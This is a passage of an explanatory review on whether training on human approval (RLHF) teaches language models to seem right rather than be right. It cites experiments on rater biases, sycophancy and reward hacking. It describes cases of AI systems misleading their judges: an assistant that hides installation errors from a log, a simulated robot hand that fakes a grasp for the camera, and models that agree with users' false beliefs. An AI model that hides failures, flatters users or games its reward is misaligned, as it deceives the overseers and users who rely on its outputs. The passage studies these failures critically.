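# Evidence that training on human approval teaches models to seem right rather than be right

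## How models are trained on approval, and what would show that they learn to seem right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage. At that stage, it may follow a question with scraps of a web page as readily as with an answer. RLHF is one of the steps that turn such a model into an assistant, and OpenAI singled it out as crucial to the first ChatGPT.

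Training on human approval is appealing because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or useful advice, but most people can compare two answers and pick the better one. Relying on human judgment is also a weakness, because people make mistakes, some of them systematic. For example, they may accept a wrong answer because it is fluent, confident and neatly laid out. Training then rewards some wrong answers, and it may make the model better at producing the kind that people accept. Ordinary evaluations cannot settle whether this happens in practice, because they usually record only what people liked.

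### From comparisons to a trained model

The method took its present shape in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The system then trained by trial and error against the reward model's predictions instead of against the person, because training needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and people could comment on less than 1% of it. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. This assumption covers slips of attention, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but not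 mistakes that are consistently biased in one direction.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same idea in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their method is still the textbook version. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons), and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for the kinds of answers the contractors preferred.

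In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. No person looked at the outputs during this step. A penalty kept the policy close to the model it started from, which had been trained to imitate the contractors' examples. This matters because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, and a policy that drifts far enough can produce outputs that score well for no reason a person would recognize.

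The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors they had never seen 69.6% of the time. So a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as a second contractor would have. But these figures measure agreement about preferences, and a preferred answer need not be true. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only the better of the ones on offer, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. The contractors' instructions also put helpfulness to the user first during training. Ouyang and colleagues had them prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

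Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several methods used at this stage of training. Others reward a model when a program verifies its answer, as in mathematics. Human approval therefore has the most influence on qualities that no program can check. Some developers also use other AI models for some of the preference judgments, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems is not public.

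### Who judges, and with how much time

Paid annotators usually rate answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a labeler who only reads a prompt may misunderstand what its author wanted. Users rate answers to their own questions, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two versions. They know what they meant, but they often ask because they do not know the answer, and they may hold opinions they would like to hear confirmed. Models can learn sycophancy from such ratings, meaning that they agree with a user's view even when it is false. Lambert's list of open questions in the field includes one, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

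Paid raters can be short of time. In a September 2025 *Guardian* article, reprinted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), Varsha Bansal reported that one rater of Google's AI outputs had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. An earlier Bloomberg investigation, summarized in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, found that contractors for Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google replied to the *Guardian* that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". The reports are decent evidence of how quickly some professional raters have to work, but much weaker evidence about what went into training any particular model.

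### Three quantities that can come apart

An output can be graded in three ways. The terms here follow *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on the subject. The first grade is true correctness, which needs a standard independent of the judges, such as a full set of software tests or the verdict of experts without a time limit. The second is the judgment of a person with limited time and information. The third is the reward model's score, which imitates that person's judgment and is the only grade used to train the policy.

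Even a careful person can misjudge an AI's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges who see only part of what happened. In its simplest example, an AI assistant is supposed to install software, and the person sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages. If the log contains no messages, the person cannot tell whether the assistant never attempted the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, a log with no messages looks better than one with an error, and training on the person's choices favours the command that hides errors. If the person is suspicious enough of logs with no messages, training no longer favours that command.

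The judge in this model draws sensible conclusions from what is visible and prefers outcomes in proportion to their expected value, so all of its error comes from what the log leaves out. Lang and colleagues prove a more general result under their assumptions about any policy that looks best to such a judge but is not. Compared with the truly best policy, it must either make the judge overestimate it by more, which they call deceptive inflation, or give up real performance to avoid being underestimated, for instance by cluttering the log with details the person would rather not read. The result extends to direct preference optimization, a popular variant of RLHF that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

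The reward model's score can also diverge from human judgment, which is the more familiar kind of failure. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizing model that was trained on an automatic score and ended up producing summaries that scored well but were barely readable. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. But a developer who reads a few of these summaries can see the problem and reject the model.

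Fooling the person is worse than fooling only the reward model, because the same spot check may then confirm the mistake. It is also harder, because the policy is trained on the reward model's score, not the verdicts of the people who will later read the output. Whatever raises the score has to work on those readers too. It may, since the reward model learned from human judgments and can inherit their blind spots. If hurried judges are impressed by quotations they don't look up, a reward model that imitates them well will give points for quotations, and a policy that produces more of them will score higher and also impress the judges.

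### What the numbers would look like

In an invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions before and after training on approval. Both times, it gets 50 right, and judges approve 45 of those right answers. They approve 20 of the 50 wrong answers before training and 32 after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (right answers out of 100) | 50% | 50% |
| Right answers that judges approve | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
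| Wrong answers that judges approve | 20 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Approval (approved answers out of 100) | 65% | 77% |
| False positive rate (approved share of the wrong answers) | 40% | 64% |
| Judges' error rate | 25% | 37% |

Out of 100 answers, the judges reject 5 right ones both before and after training, but the number of wrong ones they approve rises from 20 to 32, so their error rate rises from 25 to 37 percent. A developer who looked only at approval would see a gain of 12 points, even though the model has become no better at the task.

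Approval rising by more than correctness is the obvious sign to look for. This cannot happen while judges accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, so when it does happen, they must be responding differently to the answers. Suppose judges approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, both before and after training raises the number of right answers from 50 to 70 out of 100. They would approve 65 answers before training and 75 after it (63 right and 12 wrong). Approval rises by only 10 points while correctness rises by 20, because the judges had already approved some of the wrong answers that training corrected.

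A rise in approval without a rise in correctness may be harmless, however. Training might make the explanations clearer, so that judges approve all 50 right answers instead of 45 and still only 20 of the wrong ones. Approval then rises to 70%, and the judges make fewer errors than before. Evidence that models learn to seem right must therefore also include a rise in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges approve.

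Even the false positive rate can mislead. Suppose judges approve 20 of a model's 50 wrong answers, and training then corrects 20 of the 30 they rejected and changes nothing else. The judges now approve 20 of the 30 wrong answers that remain, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 67% even though no wrong answer has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues deal with this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

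To show that models learn to seem right, a study has to show that their answers mislead real people. A rising reward-model score shows that the policy has learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which is the purpose of the training, but not whether those answers would mislead a reader. The people judging the answers should also not know which version of the model wrote them, since they may be more lenient if they expect the trained model to be better.

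It remains difficult to establish the cause, because a model that trains for longer may become more fluent under almost any reward, and fluent mistakes are harder to catch. To tie the effect to judges' errors, an experimenter needs to train a second copy of the same starting model by the same procedure, but reward true correctness instead of imitated approval. The case that the flawed reward caused the effect would be much stronger if people accepted many more wrong answers from the model trained on imitated approval than from the second model. Equal acceptance rates would mean that the flaw was not the cause.

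All of this requires an answer key, which limits the tasks researchers can study. They can run the full set of tests on a short program or check a reading question against its agreed answer. Business plans and personal advice often have no such standard, and judges are also least able to tell good answers from merely plausible ones in these cases. The cleanest experiments therefore use tasks somewhat unlike those that cause the most concern.

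None of the tests depends on a model intending to deceive. Training raises the probability of outputs that scored well, so if answers with an invented statistic score well, invented statistics become more common. This can happen without the model representing the judge or aiming to mislead. A model might also have such an aim, but the test results would be the same. Lang and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they measure it by how far the judge overestimates the result. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour "unintended" because the developers did nothing to induce it. In earlier work, Ouyang and colleagues measured whether a model's statements were true, because measuring honesty would have required comparing those statements with the model's beliefs, which they had no way to read.

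## The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case of training that rewarded the appearance of success. The developers wanted a simulated robot to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled evaluators watching the video into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and reported that this solved the problem.

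OpenAI's whole account of the robot hand is two sentences and a short animation. The case does not appear in the paper by Christiano and colleagues. None of the paper's eight simulated robotics tasks involves grasping, and in the closest one, a robot arm has to bring its tip near a red dot. A retelling that cites the paper for the robot hand therefore has the wrong source. Any success rate or number of comparisons given for the case has no basis in either document. OpenAI called the target only an "object" and did not say whether the camera was fixed.

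### What the evaluators could see

The blog post says evaluators chose between two video clips, and the paper describes the usual procedure. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw in it. They could also click "tie" or "can't tell", and the researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the training data. The "can't tell" option helps when evaluators know they can't see enough, such as when a pendulum has swung off the screen, but evaluators who think they are watching a successful grasp have no reason to use it.

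In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward model took in the simulator's measurements and the robot's actions, while the evaluators watched a video. If OpenAI set up the grasping task in the same way, the reward model may have had the numbers it needed to tell a real grasp from a false one. However, the evaluators' choices did not train it to score the two differently.

Christiano and colleagues did anticipate a similar problem elsewhere. The standard versions of their robotics tasks deduct points for large torques (twisting forces at the joints). They removed this deduction because people cannot see torques in a video, so viewers' choices could not have taught the system to avoid them.

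### How trial and error finds a false grasp

OpenAI did not describe how the training went, but the method is enough to explain the result. The robot starts by moving at random, and some movements happen to place the hand between the camera and the object. An evaluator compares one of these clips with another in which the hand is nowhere near the object, and sensibly picks the one that looks more like a grasp. Training makes behaviour like that in the chosen clip more common, and later clips show more convincing versions of it.

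A real grasp would receive the same approval, but the robot is less likely to stumble on it, because the hand has to reach the right place in three dimensions and close around the object. To look right on camera, the hand may only need to be somewhere along the line of sight between the camera and the object. Suppose, for illustration, that random movement produces a convincing false grasp once in 100 attempts and a real grasp once in 10,000. At those rates, training would reward about 100 false grasps and one real grasp over the first 10,000 attempts. Each reward makes the false grasp more likely, and once the robot can do it reliably, switching to a real grasp brings no extra reward. This can happen even if the robot has no information about the camera or the evaluator.

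The white lines let evaluators see when the hand is in front of the object instead of around it. The evaluators then stop preferring false grasps, so the same trial and error favours real ones.

Each further comparison of the original kind would have reinforced the robot hand's false grasp. More comparisons can, however, correct a different failure described in DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a companion post about the same research. In the video game Pong, a system learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win points. This happened when feedback stopped early in training, so the reward model had to guess the value of situations nobody had judged. Christiano and colleagues tested this failure using a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so mistakes by the judge cannot explain it.

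### How much one robot hand can show

The case shows that training on people's choices can produce behaviour that misleads those people, without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI did not report how many training runs ended this way or how many evaluators were fooled. It also did not report a comparison run in which the robot earned rewards only for real grasps, as measured by the simulator. That robot might also have failed to grasp anything, but its rewards would not have encouraged it to settle in front of the camera.

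The repair took little effort, and giving judges more information has also removed the effect in some later experiments. But someone first had to notice the false grasp. That is fairly easy in a simulation, where developers can look from another angle or check the positions of the hand and the object. It is much harder to notice an error in a long document or a command whose effects don't appear on screen.

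### A theory of judges who see only part of what happens

Lang and colleagues mention the robot hand as an earlier example of evaluators misinterpreting what they see. Their theory compares the true value of what an AI system did with its apparent value, which is the evaluator's estimate. An evaluator who sees only part of what happened makes this estimate by averaging the values of the possibilities that could have produced that view, weighted by how likely each one seems. The greater the difference in apparent value between two options, the more reliably the evaluator prefers the one that looks better.

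Ordinary RLHF treats the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same view for the judge, the reward model learns how good the events look to the judge. The highest-scoring policy is therefore the one whose behavior looks best to the judge on average.

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which true value exceeds apparent value, again with a minimum of zero. They use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

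- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also a higher average apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average true value.

Their everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan what to do next.

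The theorem that a policy which looks best but is not must show at least one of these faults follows from simple accounting:

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. Evaluators must therefore either overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

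A false grasp counts as deceptive inflation if attempts at a real grasp sometimes fail visibly, because the false grasp then looks better on average. If real grasps never failed and looked identical on camera, neither behaviour would look better, so the theorem would not apply and the outcome would depend on which behaviour training found first.

### A worked case

The software-installation example shows how large the gap can be. The assistant has installed one program and can try to install another, with a 50% chance of success. It can run the installation normally or hide any error messages. Lang and colleagues assign a value of 11 to success, −4 to a visible failure, −5 to a hidden one and 1 to stopping after the first program.

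If the assistant hides a failure, the judge sees only that the first program was installed. If the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or hid a failure, the judge's estimate is −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

| | Errors shown | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True value if the installation succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| True value if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Judge's estimate if it fails | −4 | −2 |
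| Average true value | 3.5 | 3 |
| Average apparent value | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors lowers the true average by half a point but raises the apparent average by a full point, so training favours it. With these values, training would favour showing errors only if the judge were more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

However, a judge's suspicion can cause another problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the assistant should stop after the first program, for a value of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure would value that outcome at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors shown is worth −2.5 on average, and the judge values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because its visible failure at least shows that the assistant is not hiding anything.

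### When the true goal can still be recovered

Developers might try to correct for what the judge cannot see. Lang and colleagues consider a learning system that knows exactly how the judge interprets every possible view. Even with unlimited comparisons, the system can learn only how the judge values each view relative to the others. If two different sets of true values would lead to the same choices, the system cannot tell which set is right. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that the judge's choices determine the true values, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best, exactly when there is no ambiguity.

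The robot hand can illustrate how feedback fails to reveal what a judge wants. Suppose real and false grasps look identical, and the judge considers them equally likely. If a real grasp is worth 10 and a false one is worth 0, the judge's estimate is 5. The estimate would also be 5 if the values were swapped, so no number of comparisons could show which kind of grasp the judge wants. Lang and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the feedback is compatible with the worst of three actions being the best. Adding white lines solves this problem by making the two grasps look different.

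The installation example is also ambiguous, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. The system could therefore place a very high value on success with that command and keep hiding errors, even though its model of the judge was correct.

The value of each state can sometimes be recovered even when events look alike. In the theory, a sequence's value is the sum of the rewards for its states, so comparisons between other sequences can supply the missing information. In one example, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time before something recognizable happens. If the judge knows how the system behaves, this difference in timing is enough to work out the value of each state.

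Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings based on software installation. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, while the corrected version, which accounted for the judge's limited view, chose the right one in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted an ambiguity would remain. The judge was a mathematical formula, so the tests confirm that the theory works as described but not that it applies to human judges.

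Using the correction in practice would require a good model of the judge's beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the recovered values. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex situation.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler method for cases where the AI model understands the visible evidence no better than the judge does. Developers would train the reward model only on what the judge saw. For the robot hand, they would use the video instead of the simulator's measurements, so the reward model could not learn to associate the hand's actual position in a false grasp with approval.

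The theory may understate or overstate the problem. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions about the judge optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. But their theorem concerns the best-looking policy after unlimited feedback, and real training may never find that policy. *RLHS* (2025) also objects that their analysis stops when the interaction ends, so it omits later harm, such as when someone relies on software that was never installed. The proofs also don't show which mistakes people actually make. They allow the judge to hold any beliefs about what happened, however unreasonable, so the theory cannot predict whether a reader who sees the whole answer will mistake a wrong answer for a right one because it is longer or sounds more confident.

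## What human judges reward besides correctness

People who rate AI answers can read them much more quickly than they can check them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different faults lowered an answer's rating. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts, most of which came from four language models, for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of material in the request lowered it much less.

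These weights cover only the errors that crowdworkers noticed, and a second experiment suggests that they missed most of the factual ones.

### Confident wording

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, and another was to answer cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

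| Style of the answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most factual errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers' count. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. (These figures leave out answers in which the model refused the request.)

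The researchers could see the tone of each answer and knew what they were testing, so their labels may be biased too. If the 300 answers divide evenly among the five styles in the experiment, each of their percentages is based on 15 errors or fewer, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between 24.6% and 2.2% is much too large to be chance.

One of the attention checks in the first experiment suggests why tone might matter. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although whether an answer is factual doesn't depend on the question. The researchers suspect that annotators form an overall impression first and then let it influence how they judge each kind of error.

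Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that people reward confidence.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether annotators preferred answers that agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that the annotator chose an answer, with the other features held equal.

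No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Being truthful, as judged by GPT-4, also helped an answer. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the choices in comparisons set aside for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

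Sharma and colleagues also tested this directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a language model wrote one reply that corrected the user and explained why, and another that agreed with the user. To make the second reply unusually persuasive, the researchers instructed the model to deceive people and chose the attempt that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

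In this experiment, the agreeing reply won 95% of the time in one comparison and 45% in another, but the judge in both was the reward model used to train Claude 2, not a person. In the first comparison, the correction was only a short sentence such as "I don't think that's right." The second used full corrections and covered only the hardest misconceptions. Some of those are debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their misconceptions may be true.

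The crowdworkers in this test did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who do may be more receptive to sycophantic answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which users rated such answers as higher in quality and less biased.

Because a user may be right, agreement is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid and contested ones in three datasets. The preferences came from crowdworkers playing the part of users in HH-RLHF, real users in Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), and annotators from five countries in Community Alignment. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable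 one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, conclude that the data do not support the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. But Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, a larger margin than for valid factual claims. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on who is judging and what they are judging.

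These results do not contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, who estimated how agreement affects the choice between otherwise equal answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted which answers won, whatever the reason, and an answer that agrees with a valid claim often wins because it is right. They point out that a reward model trained on such comparisons may still learn to reward agreement in general. An AI model did their grading too, although it matched the human graders' majority verdict on 92% of 299 test examples.

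### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three datasets: human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, upvotes on technical answers, and comparisons generated by an AI model. All three leaned slightly towards longer answers, but reward models trained on them relied on length much more heavily. On the human comparisons, the correlation between an answer's length and the score the reward model gave it was 0.72.

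Singhal and colleagues then balanced the human comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. A reward model trained on the balanced data no longer favoured length (the correlation was −0.13), but its accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Without length to rely on, the model had apparently learned little about how people choose.

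Preferring longer answers can be reasonable, since they often contain more information. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. In a study they cite, Kabir and colleagues found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, conversational style.

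In 2024, Chatbot Arena responded to such concerns by publishing rankings that adjust for style. It added length, headings, lists and bold text to the statistical model that turns votes into scores, and some chatbots moved noticeably up or down. The adjustment treats padding and useful detail alike, so it may also remove credit that a longer answer deserves.

### Expressed uncertainty and missed errors

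If people reward confidence, they may also give lower ratings to answers that express doubt. In the experiment on tone by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious answers received the lowest ratings. But the instruction to sound unfamiliar with the topic also changed the content of the answers. The refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%, and some of the other answers became useless. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. People had good reason to dislike this answer. A fairer test would compare answers that are identical except for an expression of doubt.

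Training could also make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, and clearly less so afterwards. We would expect this if annotators penalized doubt, but other steps in post-training could also have caused it. The test also measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to each option, which annotators never see, so it is weak evidence of how they react to cautious wording.

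*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) reported a related change in three families of models. Earlier models often avoided answering questions. Larger models trained more heavily to follow instructions were more likely to give plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions. The models' size and training changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from human feedback. The models are also now several generations old.

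### Judges who never learn the right answer

People might become better judges as they gain experience with an AI system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The students knew only that the model might not always be correct.

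In one experiment with 420 students, some students had four conversations in which the model argued for the right answer, and others had four in which it argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth conversation, the model argued for the wrong answer with all of them, on a question that the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. Another group received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations gave up their correct answer in the fifth.

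| The model's first four answers | Student saw the correct answers | Student never saw them |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the model that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that could be chance). An earlier experiment without feedback ended with a question the students had been unsure about. The model persuaded 90% of them if it had been right before and 89% if it had been wrong.

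The arguments mattered as well as the source. Overall, conversations changed students' answers 42% of the time, while one-line hints from the same assistant changed them 17% of the time. In another experiment, people trusted AI advisors more than human ones (83% versus 65%).

The students were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversations of the two earliest experiments, which were about questions they felt sure of, the model persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The advantage of being right disappeared on questions they were unsure about.

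GPT-4.5 was following instructions to persuade, so these experiments don't show that training on approval produces such behaviour. They are more informative about the judges. An annotator who compares two answers without learning which was right is more like the students who received no feedback.

### Judgments that people barely hold

Some annotators may have no firm opinion about the answers they rate. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. In four trials per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps.

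In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. Wu then displayed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

The finding suggests that a written justification is weak evidence of a considered preference. It does not mean that 91% of human feedback is wrong, because annotation platforms do not normally swap people's choices. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of them. The participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time, little more than chance.

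Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations are not preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases in which the same person rated two almost identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

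Ghafouri and colleagues report a higher inconsistency rate of 36% for PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. But they judged the requests in more than half of those comparisons to differ in harmfulness, so different ratings could be correct. Among the 281 comparisons of equivalent requests, 29% had ratings that differed by more than 15 points, and 17% had ratings that differed by more than 30.

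Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation of careless work, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. They accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that it is still unclear how common the problem is in the data developers use.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

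Unstable judgments don't necessarily teach a model to seem right. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference in scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that judges choose A. Suppose A is right, B is wrong, and attentive judges choose A 90% of the time. The reward model should then score A higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If half the judges instead choose at random, A is chosen only 70% of the time and the difference shrinks to about 0.85. With enough comparisons, the reward model still learns that A is better.

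Now suppose the judges are all paying attention, but B sounds more confident and 60% of them choose it. The reward model should then score B higher by about 0.4. A million more comparisons from similar judges would only make that wrong result more certain.

Wu tested the effect of random errors by swapping labels in HH-RLHF before training reward models. Swapping 10% of them reduced the accuracy of a small reward model by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for this model and 33% for a larger one.

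Random errors still did some harm. When Wu swapped half the labels, which left no information about what people preferred, the correlation between the small model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Noisy feedback may therefore make a reward model more dependent on superficial features. The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the most closely matched 30% of pairs wiped out almost everything the reward models learned, while swapping them on the clearest 30% did much less damage. People are probably also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

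Inconsistent annotators can also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated requests as less harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This does not prove that the remaining verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

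The measured preference for agreement is small but systematic. If agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, agreement adds about 0.24 points of reward under the Bradley–Terry formula. That is too little to offset an error that judges can see, but it may decide which answer they choose when they can't tell which is right. A model trained against the reward can earn those points whenever a user states an opinion.

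## How optimization enlarges a bias in human judgment

The effect of a small bias in the reward on a model's answers depends on how strongly developers optimize against that reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out this relationship for sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Their mathematics applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, including being convincing but wrong.

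Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 80% of the time and a convincing wrong answer 20% of the time, and judges comparing the two choose the wrong one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model should then score the wrong answer higher by ln(73/27), or about 1.

### How training reweights the answers

In RLHF, the policy gains from reward and pays for moving away from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues write the quantity that training maximizes as:

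average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

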